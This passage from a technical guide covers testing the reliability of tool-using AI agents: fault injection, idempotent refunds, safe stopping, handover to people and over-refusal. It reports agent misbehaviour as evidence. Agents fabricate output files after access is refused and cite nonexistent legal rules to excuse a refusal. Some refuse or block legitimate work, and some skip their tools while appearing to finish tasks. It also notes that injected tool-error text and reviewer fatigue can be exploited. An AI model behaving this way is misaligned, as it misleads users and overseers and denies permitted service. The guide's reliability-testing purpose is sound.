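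Runs classed as "completed" need a further check, because an agent can finish a task without relying on its tools. One agent tested by Iannillo and colleagues was supposed to convert units with a tool but computed every conversion from memory. The grader gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. About 6% of the runs with faults followed this pattern, and most of the agents did the same about as often in runs without faults. A refund agent that correctly guesses the price of a lamp produces the right ledger entry by luck, so the tester should also confirm that the amount came from a tool result.

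### Mild faults and harsh faults

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, tested agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and checked the final state of each simulated system. A random draw before every tool call determined whether it would fail. The agents used one of two designs: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions, and Reflexion, which also has the model reflect on its failures. With two runs of each task per design, each kind of fault had 80 runs:

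| Faults injected | Success rate | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 98.75% | 1 |
| Partial replies only | 97.5% | 2 |
| A mixture | 96.25% | 3 |
| Rate limits only | 93.75% | 5 |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage and suggests that a variety of faults may help agents adapt. Only four runs separate the best result from the worst, so neither conclusion is well supported. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, a difference that is also too small to show that reflection makes recovery worse. The paper also reports that faults lowered reliability by 7.5% and 10% for the two designs. These drops are hard to reconcile with a 96.25% success rate, unless they include the runs in which Gupta also reworded the requests.

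Iannillo and colleagues wanted the faults they injected to resemble those that developers report. They collected 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 public repositories of tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They used GPT-4o to identify the discussions that described failures and to classify those failures by type and persistence. Of the usable reports, 71% described explicit errors and 10% described late or missing replies. Most of the rest described content that was wrong or slightly altered but still had a valid form. Of the reported failures, 91% were permanent, 8% intermittent and less than 1% transient.

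The team then injected faults in these proportions into 25 tasks, using three harnesses and two open-weight models. A language model graded each result from 0 to 10. The average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23, although more than 90% of the runs still finished with an answer. By far the most common outcome, in 56% of the runs, was a noticeably worse result than without faults.

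### Whether larger models cope better

The two models were gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, named for their approximate parameter counts in billions. Iannillo and colleagues conclude that, for this pair, greater scale does not improve fault tolerance. With faults injected, the larger model kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. It also finished 91.1% of these runs, against 95.6% for the smaller model, but about half of that gap was present without faults, and the rest could be chance.

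The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The estimated difference in the share of the score kept is −0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.37. Agents kept only about 0.40 of their score on average, so the interval is consistent with a large advantage in either direction.

The design also gave a better model little chance to show its ability. The injector drew a fault at the first tool call, and a permanent fault then affected every later call to every tool. In 73% of draws, all tools returned errors or never replied for the rest of the run. No model can retrieve an order record then. The best it can do is report the problem, and the grader usually gave that no credit. One agent said it couldn't reach a map service and offered to try another approach, but it scored zero on every measure. The experiment is good evidence that a larger model can't complete a task when every tool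 is broken, but it hardly tests whether a larger model is better at retrying a call or finding another tool.

The harnesses may have mattered more. Agents in LangChain lost somewhat less performance than those in the other two. After a failure, agents in one harness usually tried a different tool, while agents in the others more often stopped using tools. The statistical evidence for a difference in fault tolerance is borderline, and the agents that switched tools also encountered about four times as many faults per run because they made more calls.

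### Recovery in the harness

A developer can also write recovery rules into the harness. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) presents an orchestrator that infers the kind of fault from its symptoms and chooses a matching response. It repeats a call after a timeout, repairs arguments that a tool has rejected, fetches stale data again, and consults another source when two results conflict. A verifier then checks the result, and a budget limits the number of attempts.

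The pair compared this method with simple retries and with replanning the whole task, giving each the same number of recovery attempts:

| Method | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry only | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| Replan everything | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Match the response to the fault | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |

Matching the response to the fault helps most when the agent has only one attempt. With five attempts, simple retries do almost as well, but this is partly an effect of the simulation. The injector draws at random again for each attempt, so stale data can disappear on a retry, whereas a real cache may return the same old record all five times.

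That comparison used simulated tools and decisions, with no language model, which isolates the effect of the recovery rules but leaves out the mistakes a model would make. In a smaller test with a live model, all three methods completed every one of 90 runs. This showed that the recovery code works with a model, but not that any method is better than the others.

### How an error reaches the model

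When the harness has no rule for a fault, it normally returns the error to the model as a tool result. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) studied whether the form of this message affects what the model does next. They used three kinds of error: temporary errors, after which the agent should try again; errors it can fix by changing an argument; and errors such as a refused permission, after which it should stop and tell the user. When the message had the usual form, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters retried a call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases.

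The researchers then had the software restate the error in a note and add a sentence of guidance for that kind of error. The note's position could matter as much as its wording. After errors that retrying could not fix, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases with no note. It stopped in only 2% when the software deleted the failed call and added the note to the user's earlier message, but in 100% when the software left the failed call in place and put the same note in a new message after it. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B also almost never stopped with the first form of the note and almost always stopped with the second. For the remaining models, the form made little difference on average, and one did slightly worse with the new message, so a developer should test both forms with the model the agent will use.

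A small trial with a coding agent shows how much the outcome classes can differ. The agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access, then write a result file. Each model attempted six tasks:

| Model and form | Reported the problem | Wrote a file anyway | Requests to the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, usual form | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 7.7 on average |
| Qwen3-32B, usual form | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3.8 on average |
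| Both, with the note | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 1 |

Because the agent never received any data, it fabricated every file it wrote. No run could have completed the task, so a plain success rate would have been zero in every row and would not have shown the improvement.

The method has two risks for the shop. A note that recommends retrying is fine for a look-up but could cause a second payment, and Woo and colleagues advise using such notes only for calls that are safe to repeat. The note also copies the tool's error text into a user message, which the model may treat as more authoritative, so an attacker who controls the error text could plant instructions in it.

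### Faults in messages between agents

The shop might divide its work among several agents, with one examining the photograph, another checking the evidence and a third deciding on the refund. If the message about the photograph arrives without the description of the damage, the agent deciding on the refund may continue as if nothing were missing.

Zhou and colleagues injected such faults into three arrangements of agents on 100 tasks, including web administration, software repair and office work. They compared the message before and after each injection to confirm that the fault had taken effect, which it did in 15,882 of the 16,200 runs scheduled in their main experiment. In total, 80.2% of these runs failed. Among the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, but the rate depended heavily on the fault:

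| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| A valid message with content missing | 76.2% |
| A message with altered meaning | 26.3% |
| An old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| A request that never arrived | 2.3% |
| Evidence that never arrived or missed its deadline | 0% |

An agent waiting for a message can notice when none arrives, but it has no such signal when a well-formed message arrives missing three of its fields.

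The arrangement of the agents strongly affected the success rate. When evidence had only one path to the deciding agent, about 3% of faulty runs succeeded, compared with 53.0% when a second path carried a copy. The researchers deliberately left the second path intact, so the comparison measures the benefit of a working backup, not how often a backup would survive a real network failure. Across comparable runs, adding the second path rescued 19% to 27% of failures, while changing the model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%, which supports the view that a better model can't make up for information it never received.

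Losing a message did less damage when the agents could get the information again. In one set of 110 web-administration runs, a tool result was lost partway through. The agents later received another table of data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

### Why the results differ

Some of these experiments suggest that agents handle faults well, and others that faults ruin most of their work. The experiments differ in persistence and in how they score an agent that honestly stops:

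| Experiment | How long faults last | Score for an honest stop | Result with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | New draw for each call | Failure | 94–99% of runs succeed |
| Suresh Babu and Agrawal | New draw for each attempt | Failure | 94.5% succeed with simple retries |
| Iannillo and colleagues | 91% permanent | Usually zero | Score falls from 8.08 to 3.23 |
| Zhou and colleagues | One stage of the work | Failure | 19.8% of runs succeed |

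Whether faults persist probably explains most of the gap between the first two rows and the third. When each call has its own random chance of failing, an agent that retries will usually succeed. Princeton's robustness test was milder still, because its injector retried failed calls before the agent saw an error. The scoring makes the third result look somewhat worse than it was, but giving full marks for every honest stop would not remove the drop, because more than half of the runs ended in a poorer answer instead.

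Part of the failure rate in the last row comes from a strict definition of success. For some tasks, the final answer must be based on evidence that arrived intact. One run gave the correct answer but counted as a failure because the message had lost three required fields. A benchmark that checked only the answer would have passed that run. The stricter rule suits a shop that needs to justify its refunds, but its scores aren't comparable with those from answer-only benchmarks.

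Scoring may also help explain conflicting results from Woo and colleagues. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, their note raised the pass rate on explicit errors by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones, but it made no measurable difference on another benchmark, Loud/Quiet. A ToolMaze run with a permanent fault passes if the agent stops. Loud/Quiet is scored on the final state after a conversation of several turns, which one better decision may not change. However, much of the ToolMaze gain came from temporary faults, so lenient scoring can't be the whole explanation.

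Iannillo and colleagues took the fault types and their proportions from real reports, which makes the mixture more realistic than one chosen by hand. But the source of the faults matters less than it seems, because much of the damage in the experiment came from every tool failing at once, which those reports rarely describe.

### Why plausible wrong data is harder to detect

An error message shows that something has gone wrong, even if the agent misunderstands the cause, but a price of €180 for the €120 lamp gives no such sign. The agent can discover the mistake only by checking the price against another source, such as the invoice or the payment record. The harness's limits may also miss it, because a €180 refund is below the €200 limit and, if the harness takes the amount paid from the same faulty record, also appears to stay within the price.

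Agents also keep working with corrupted data. When Iannillo and colleagues injected permanent faults, agents made an average of 7.5 calls that returned wrong content, compared with 4.2 that returned an error. The agents seem to have stopped sooner when a tool visibly failed.

Suresh Babu and Agrawal tested this kind of fault separately by replacing correct results with wrong but plausible ones. Without a verifier, between 13.2% and 17.6% of completed outputs were silently wrong, whichever recovery method the harness used. Retrying and replanning didn't help because nothing triggered them. With a simulated verifier that caught every planted error, the rate fell to zero, which shows the value of perfect checking but not how to achieve it. With a live model and the usual mixture of faults, switching on the verifier raised the success rate from 96.7% to 100%, a difference of one run in 30.

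Their rate of 13–18% is a share of completed outputs, so it can't be compared directly with Zhou and colleagues' 20.7%, which is a share of failures. As a share of all injected runs with complete records, the 20.7% becomes 15.6%.

Developers can add checks for wrong data, but each check must test a known property of the data. Woo and colleagues describe another team's monitors, which attach a notice to any tool result that breaks a stated rule and list tools that could help. These monitors raised success on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. For the refund agent, such a monitor could flag a record dated before the latest refund, or one whose price differs from the invoice. But it will miss a wrong price if the invoice and the order record both draw on the same wrong database entry.

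### What simulated faults leave out

Injected errors are often cruder than real ones. To imitate wrong output, Iannillo and colleagues replaced about a third of the words in a reply with random values. An agent can notice a garbled record more easily than one wrong digit in a price, so the test probably understates how often realistic errors would go undetected. Their injector also didn't imitate changed schemas or shortened replies, and only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired were transient or intermittent.

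The reports behind the mixture are also biased, because developers are more likely to report a fault they can reproduce than one that vanished before anyone could investigate. The reports show how common each fault is relative to the others, but not how often a working service fails. The researchers therefore describe their mixture as a stress test. A shop that wants to estimate its own losses has to take fault rates from its own logs.

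Most experiments also test one run at a time, but a real outage affects many customers at once. If the payment service slows down and 300 refund agents each repeat their calls three times, the extra requests can prolong the outage. If each agent then correctly hands over its case, four members of staff may receive 300 cases. To test this, the shop can run many simulated claims at once against a copy of its systems, with a fake payment service that slows down as requests increase.

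After a real incident, the tester can also save the tool replies with their timing, remove the customers' details and turn the replies into a new fault for the injector. This preserves combinations of problems that nobody would have thought of, such as an order record that arrives late, in the old format and with yesterday's price.

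## Interrupted actions, safe stopping and handover to a person

The refund agent decides to pay €50 for the scratched lamp in order 4417. The harness sends the request to the payment service, but the connection drops before a reply arrives. The service may have made the payment or never received the request, and the harness can't determine which.

If the harness sends the €50 refund request again, the customer may receive €100. The shop's limits won't prevent this, because €100 is below both the €200 limit and the €120 the customer paid. If the harness treats the payment as complete, the customer may get an apology but no money. If it reverses the refund as a precaution, it may take €50 from a customer who never received the refund. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) call these errors a duplicated effect, a missing effect and an orphaned compensation,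 respectively. Stopping avoids all three errors but leaves it unknown whether the refund went through.

### Keys, records, checks and reversals

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a customer's address is idempotent, but paying €50 is not. An idempotency key, a unique code that the harness attaches to the request, makes a payment safe to repeat. If the payment service receives the same code again, it doesn't pay a second time.

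According to *Idempotent requests*, a page in the payment company Stripe's documentation, version 1 of Stripe's API saves the response to the first request with a given key and returns it for every repeat, even if that response was a server error. A harness that retries after such an error with the same key will therefore get the same error again. Stripe rejects a repeat whose parameters differ from the original. Keys can expire once they are at least 24 hours old, after which Stripe treats the same request as a new one.

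With an agent, the model may itself request the refund again after a timeout. If the harness creates a new key for every tool call, the service will treat this as a second refund. Computing the key from the contents of the call is safer but still fails if the model changes the amount to €55 in the second request. The harness should instead assign one key to the refund on this claim and reuse it whatever the model requests.

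The key also has to survive a crash. Before contacting the payment service, the harness writes a durable action record to disk with the order, amount, key and the status "in flight". When the reply arrives, it changes the status to "completed". If the harness restarts and finds a record still marked "in flight", the payment may already have gone through.

To find out whether the action went through, the harness reconciles its record with the target system, the outside system that carries out the action. In this example, it queries the payment service for a payment with the original request's key. If the payment exists, the harness marks the record as completed. If not, it sends the request again with the same key. If the query is inconclusive, the record stays open and a person takes over.

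A compensating action reverses an effect that shouldn't have happened, such as a refund on the wrong order, but it may not restore the original situation. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes a settled payment as irreversible. Even if the shop can charge the card again, the customer may already have spent the refund.

For the €50 refund with the lost reply, the options work out as follows:

| What the harness does | If the service had paid | If it had not |
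|---|---|---|
| Retries with a new key | Customer gets €100 | Customer gets €50 |
| Assumes success | Customer has €50 | Customer has nothing |
| Reverses the refund unchecked | Customer loses the €50 they were owed | Customer pays €50 for nothing |
| Stops | Customer has €50, but the shop doesn't know | Customer has nothing, and the shop doesn't know |
| Retries with the same key | Customer has €50 | Customer gets €50 |
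| Checks, then acts | Harness records the €50 | Harness sends the request again |

Checks can be wrong too, because a new payment may take a few seconds to appear in the service's records. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) used simulated tools that sometimes acted and then timed out, or showed an old state when the harness checked. In one task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault rate, agents that retried immediately produced duplicates in 72% of runs, compared with 20% when the harness checked first and attached a key. Each figure comes from only 25 runs, and the first group was prompted not to check, which made those agents especially careless. In a separate trial, agents that checked but never retried did at least as well as agents that retried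 when the check found no effect.

Developers can't assume that a tool supports keys or status checks. Trofimov and Novikov examined the standard hints attached to 98,291 tools on public Model Context Protocol servers. A hint can mark a call as safe to repeat, but no standard hint describes a key, a status check or a reversal. About 26% of the tools had no hints, and the share rose to 47% after excluding one publisher that supplied 45% of the tools. A tool may still describe these features elsewhere, so the tester should send the same request twice to a test version of the payment service and count the payments.

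Developers should also decide in advance how to reverse each action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that a model may invent the reversal and its inputs if it is asked to find them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether a compensating action can reverse them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for those that cannot be reversed.

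### The November 2026 study

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested these mechanisms in a runtime, the part of a harness that carries out tool calls. Xu collected 96 replies from two language models to 24 invented cases, then replayed the replies in 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. About 4,000 trials on each platform had no faults. The rest covered ten fault classes: invalid authorisation, crashes at three points around the action, a lost or delayed reply, a failure to save evidence or to mark an action as completed, pauses and stops, repeated requests, and tampering with the evidence.

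Each tool call went to a small database that could add an alert, write a ticket or move a case to a new state. The database kept a record of what it had done, separate from the runtime's, so Xu could detect an action that happened twice even when the runtime recorded it only once.

The full runtime combined authorisation, an action record, keys, reconciliation and sealed evidence. Xu compared it with three simpler runtimes and with versions of the full one that lacked particular parts. The following counts were the same on both platforms:

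| Runtime | Repeated effects after a crash or repeated request | Outcomes left ambiguous after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |
| Full, without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |
| Each of the three simpler ones | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |

Without reconciliation, the runtime never repeated an action, but after every crash it could not determine whether the action had happened. In the refund case, the customer would receive €50 once, but the shop could not confirm it. The simpler runtimes left fewer outcomes ambiguous, probably because a successful repeat removes the uncertainty but creates a duplicate.

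In the original trials, Xu couldn't verify that the lost and delayed replies had occurred as planned, so a later set tested them again. Each simpler runtime repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, while the full runtime never repeated it. All 66 involved alerts or tickets. The operation that moved a case to a new state never happened twice, because the database first checked that the case was still in the old state. The shop could protect refunds similarly, by requesting that the total refunded on order 4417 be raised from €0 to €50, which can succeed only once.

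Xu tested the runtime without its action record and three related functions. In one comparison, all 170 actions took effect without a completed entry in the runtime's records, compared with none for the full runtime. Recovery succeeded in 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full runtime. Because Xu removed the four functions together, we can't tell which of them matters most.

On Windows, the full runtime handled 3.0 operations a second, about one-seventh as many as the simplest, which handled 20.6. On Linux, the figures were 41.9 and 318.8. The slowdown would hardly matter to a shop that receives 10,000 claims a month, or about one every four minutes, but it might matter to a system that makes thousands of calls a minute.

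The full runtime also marked an action as completed only after saving evidence of it. When Xu made those writes fail, 75 of 100 trials ended unresolved, even though the runtime had already sent the action to the database. In the refund agent, such a failure could leave a claim open after the customer has received the money, and a person would have to close it. A shop could instead let the agent continue without evidence, but it should make that choice before a failure happens.

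The study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, although Xu has submitted a later version with more authors to a journal. Its code and data are not public. Xu built the runtimes, the database and the faults, so the experiment can't show how real payment services behave. The trials reuse 24 cases, so zero duplicates in 200 trials is weaker evidence than zero in 200 different claims, and the agreement between Windows and Linux is not an independent replication. Xu froze the model replies, so the results don't show what a model would request after an ambiguous outcome. Many of the differences follow from the design, since a runtime without protection against repeats will repeat actions. The study is more useful for showing that preventing duplicates and resolving uncertainty need separate mechanisms than for estimating how often duplicates or unresolved outcomes occur.

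### Stopping in a safe state

A safe stopping state is one in which the agent can remain until a person arrives without making matters worse. For the refund agent, this requires that:

- no tool call is still waiting for a reply;
- every action the agent started is complete, reversed or recorded as unknown;
- the customer has received no false statement about the money;
- a particular person or queue has received the case.

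Stopping at an arbitrary moment may satisfy none of these conditions. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a lamp that hasn't shipped yet for the shop's last mirror. If the agent cancels the lamp and then stops, the customer has neither, and someone else may buy the mirror. The agent should reserve the mirror before it cancels the lamp, so that a stop between the two steps does less harm. Trofimov and Novikov give a similar example in which an agent with a €1,500 travel budget books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. It then notices that the total is over budget and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

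A safe state can become unsafe over time. If the agent stops after the payment service's reply is lost and somebody resumes it three days later, the service may have deleted the idempotency key, and a retry could pay again. The harness should therefore check whether the payment went through before it resumes an old action.

The shop needs two ways to stop the agent. An ordinary stop lets the agent finish or reverse the step it is working on. An emergency stop, for when the agent is paying strangers, immediately blocks all further payments, and staff resolve the unknown outcomes afterwards.

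### Testing stop, resume and undo

To test recovery, the tester kills the harness at each point around the payment and starts it again on the same claim:

```python
CUTS = ["before_record", "before_payment", "after_payment",
        "after_reply", "before_message"]

def refund_50():
    return CannedModel([
        tool_call("issue_refund", order="4417", amount=50.00),
        text("We have refunded €50."),
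    ])

@pytest.mark.parametrize("cut", CUTS)
def test_restart_pays_once(cut):
    shop = FakeShop(order="4417", customer="c81", paid=120.00)
    claim = dict(customer="c81", claim="902",
                 message="The base of the lamp is scratched.")
    run_agent(refund_50(), shop, **claim, kill_at=cut)
    run_agent(refund_50(), shop, **claim)

    assert shop.payments == [50.00]
    assert shop.open_actions == []
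```

After the restart, the canned model requests the refund again, as a real model might. A harness without a key or a record then pays twice if the crash came after the payment. If the crash came just before the payment, a harness that treats every interrupted action as completed never pays the refund. The tester should repeat the test with a real model, which may request a different amount after the restart or tell the customer something false.

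To test an ordinary stop, the tester presses the stop button at the same points and confirms that no new action begins. The check must cover retries already queued and any overnight job that can also issue refunds.

Resuming is also risky because the world may have changed while the agent was paused. In one test, a member of staff refunds the €50 by hand during the pause. The manual payment has a different key, so the payment service won't treat the agent's request as a repeat. The agent can avoid issuing a second refund only by checking the ledger again.

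The same thing can happen when a developer restores an agent to an earlier point in its conversation. The agent's context no longer contains the payment, but the customer still has the money. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes how software duplicates irreversible actions when it replays side effects after a restart. It found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offered any way to roll back. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together and keeps a memory of earlier attempts. That works for files in a sandbox, but the shop can't restore a bank's records to an earlier state, so the harness has to add the payment to the restored context.

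To test undo, the tester saves the shop's state, performs an action, reverses it and compares the result with the saved state. The reversal should leave a trace in the ledger but otherwise restore everything. The tester then asks the harness to undo a payment that never happened, which should change nothing, and to undo the same payment twice, which should reverse it only once. A crash can also interrupt a reversal, so each reversal needs its own key and record.

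### When to hand over

Handing a case to a person costs money, so the agent shouldn't do it whenever it has the slightest doubt. Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is wrong, L the cost of a wrong decision and C the cost of a review. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is p × L. If a reviewer takes the case and always decides correctly, the cost is C. The agent should therefore hand over when

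p × L > C, or p > C / L.

If a wrong decision costs €150 and a review costs €6, the limit is 6/150, or 4%. The agent should act alone only when its confidence is above 96%. The limit varies with the cost of a mistake:

| Cost of a wrong decision | Cost of a review | Agent acts alone above |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | €6 | 70% confidence |
| €50 | €6 | 88% |
| €150 | €6 | 96% |
| €600 | €6 | 99% |

Abbas and colleagues argue that the full amount of an erroneous refund overstates the damage, because the refund mainly moves money from one party to another. They would also count the customer's loss from a wrong refusal, which a shop looking only at its own accounts would miss. They would keep some harms, such as the disclosure of sensitive personal data, out of this calculation and instead set a maximum tolerated probability that no saving elsewhere could justify exceeding.

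The rule also depends on good calibration, and agents are often overconfident. If the agent reports 97% confidence on a group of claims but is right on only 85%, acting alone costs an average of 0.15 × €150 = €22.50 per claim, nearly four times the cost of a review. The shop should set the limit from past claims with known outcomes rather than rely on the agent's reported confidence. Even if the agent made no errors in a group, the shop would need about 75 such claims to be 95% confident that the group's error rate is below 4%.

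Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a measurement from READY in which two systems differed by 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. With 10,000 claims a month, the first would need 960 more reviews a month, or €5,760 at €6 each.

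The agent also has to hand over early enough for the reviewer to decide whether an action should go ahead. If it asks about a €150 payment only after making it, the reviewer can no longer stop the payment. Pan and colleagues list late escalation and endless retries among the ways an agent's control loop can fail.

### Overloaded reviewers and careless approval

Reviewers miss errors too. If a reviewer catches a share d of the agent's wrong decisions, a review prevents an expected loss of only d × p × L, and the rule becomes

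p > C / (d × L).

With d at 70%, the limit for the €150 case rises from 4% to 5.7%, so the agent should act alone above 94.3% confidence. The limit rises because the review is worth less, not because the agent has become more trustworthy, so the shop might do better to improve the review.

The share of errors that reviewers catch depends on how many cases they receive. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with one system that sends its reviewer five actions a day and another that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, a tired reviewer is likely to click "approve" without reading. In the shop, careful reviewers might receive 500 claims a month, including 100 wrong decisions, and catch 90 of the errors. If a stricter limit sends them 3,000 claims with 150 wrong decisions and their catch rate falls to half, they will catch only 75, even though the shop pays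 for six times as many reviews.

These numbers are invented, but companies that build agents report the same problem. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity describe approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argues for escalating only uncertain or high-impact actions. Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit this fatigue, for example by flooding reviewers with requests or writing summaries that make a harmful action look harmless. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, as another cause of the problem, and warns that reviewers can eventually lose the skills they need to judge a case.

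Direct measurements are still scarce. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in their reviews but missed defects that produced no warning, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. The paper also cites MAP, a study of 86 deployed systems, in which 74% relied primarily on human evaluation. The 36-person study shows that a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence of a good review, but it is small and concerns code, so it can't be used to estimate how many refund errors reviewers would catch.

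The shop can measure how carefully its reviewers check proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting wrong proposals that the harness will block even if somebody approves them. A reviewer who approves a claim in two seconds can't have examined the photograph. If the shop plants 40 wrong refunds in a month and reviewers catch 28, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 82%. The tester should spread the planted cases over the working day, since results from nine in the morning are weak evidence of how reviewers perform in the last hour of a shift.

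The tester must also check what the agent hands over. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests measuring how soon a person acknowledges the case and has competent control of it, what information arrives, and what the agent does in the meantime. For the lost confirmation, the tester can give a member of staff only the agent's note and ask them to finish the case. If the note reads "refund failed", the person could pay again. A good note records that the agent requested a €50 refund and that the outcome is unknown, and it includes the key to look up and what the customer has been told.

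### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law will require high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, under the provision on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Technical and organisational measures are mandatory, but fail-safe plans are optional. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Recital 75, an explanatory passage reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75* page, describes such plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when something abnormal happens or it leaves its predetermined boundaries.

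The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what human oversight of a high-risk system should make possible, including interrupting the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state", and staying aware of automation bias.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The law firm Cuatrecasas gives the new dates in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms them in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates. An agent that handles ordinary shop refunds probably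 falls into neither group, so Article 15 would not require its developers to build a fail-safe plan even after those dates.

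## Bad decisions that pass every check

Suppose a new version of the refund agent refuses every damage claim. It accepts valid claims as input, looks up the right order, asks for a photograph and then writes a polite refusal. It stays within every limit because it never pays anything. Its decisions are the same in October as in September, and an outage at the payment service can't make it pay twice. Its refund of €0 on the lamp also passes the test that the amount lies between €0 and €120.

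One case with a known answer, such as the lamp that arrived in pieces, would expose this agent. But an agent that pays for broken items and refuses every claim for a scratch would pass that case, and the shop relies most on the agent's judgment for scratches. Red Hat distinguishes tests of whether an agent works from evaluations of whether it works well, and this agent would pass only the tests.

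Bajaj uses "evaluation blindness" to describe a system that is failing while every measurement in use looks normal. Bajaj classed 53% of 36 public incidents with verifiable records as silent, but published incidents are not a random sample of failures.

### What more limits can do

The shop could require a refund of at least €40 whenever a customer sends a photograph of a scratch. This would stop the blanket refusals, but the agent would then have to pay customers who knowingly bought a scratched display lamp at a discount, or whose "scratch" is a mark that wipes off. A developer can add an exception for display items, because the order record lists them. But to exclude marks that wipe off, somebody has to interpret the photograph, and the rule was supposed to replace that judgment.

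Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined 126 written requirements for customer-service agents, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant, and judged that code could enforce 93 of them (74%). Nearly all of those 93 needed only simple checks. The other 33 concerned tone, invented information, the order of a procedure, or terms that need interpretation. For example, an airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. The researchers mention that a developer could instead block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that rule, but it would also deny compensation to a customer who asks for "some money back".

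Strict limits can also reward refusal. Suppose one version of the refund agent settles 800 of 1,000 test claims well and breaks a rule in 4, while another refuses all 1,000. A release gate that allows no violations would reject the first and accept the second. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives full marks for compliance and outcome consistency to an agent that fails every task without breaking a rule, so developers have to read these scores alongside accuracy.

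*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal is a poor basis for agent safety because it blocks an action entirely, when the aim is usually to limit its scope. For the scratched lamp, a sensible amount is often somewhere between nothing and the full €120.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) counts correct refusals separately from over-refusals, its term for false rejections. In preliminary results for 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rates of both over-refusal (7%) and unsafe action (2%), and Mistral Large 3 had the highest (33% and 58%). The two rates mostly rose together, which suggests that models often over-refuse because they fail to tell permitted requests from forbidden ones, rather than because they are cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, with 4% unsafe actions and 17% over-refusals. The exact figures should be read with care, because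 Llama-3.3-70B's rates for completing legitimate tasks (97%) and over-refusing (10%) add up to more than 100%.

An agent can also give a false reason for refusing. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) describes agents that receive an empty result from a broken tool and then tell the user that a nonexistent privacy or legal rule prevents an answer. A tester who reads only the message may mark the refusal as good compliance.

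Additional checks can cause bad refusals. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran two agents on τ²-Bench's airline and retail tasks, for 2,160 runs in total. In some runs, a second model reviewed each change to the database before the agent made it. In 11.1% of runs without this review, agents made a change they should have withheld, and the review did not significantly reduce this rate. In one retail run, the reviewing model rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the order's status. The software had cut off a tool result at character 800, and the status began at character 950.

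Hong and colleagues, by contrast, report that checks written in code kept task completion steady or improved it. The results may differ because these checks read the complete record, whereas Im's reviewing model was given a shortened one.

### Assessing the decision itself

The shop has five ways to find out whether the agent's decisions are good:

| Method | Main cost | Result for an agent that refuses every scratch |
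|---|---|---|
| Experts review a sample of runs | €6 per review | Experts reject many of the refusals |
| Paired cases | Experts' time to write each pair | Light and deep scratches get the same answer |
| Decision rates across groups | Little, if the shop holds the data | The rate is 0% in every group |
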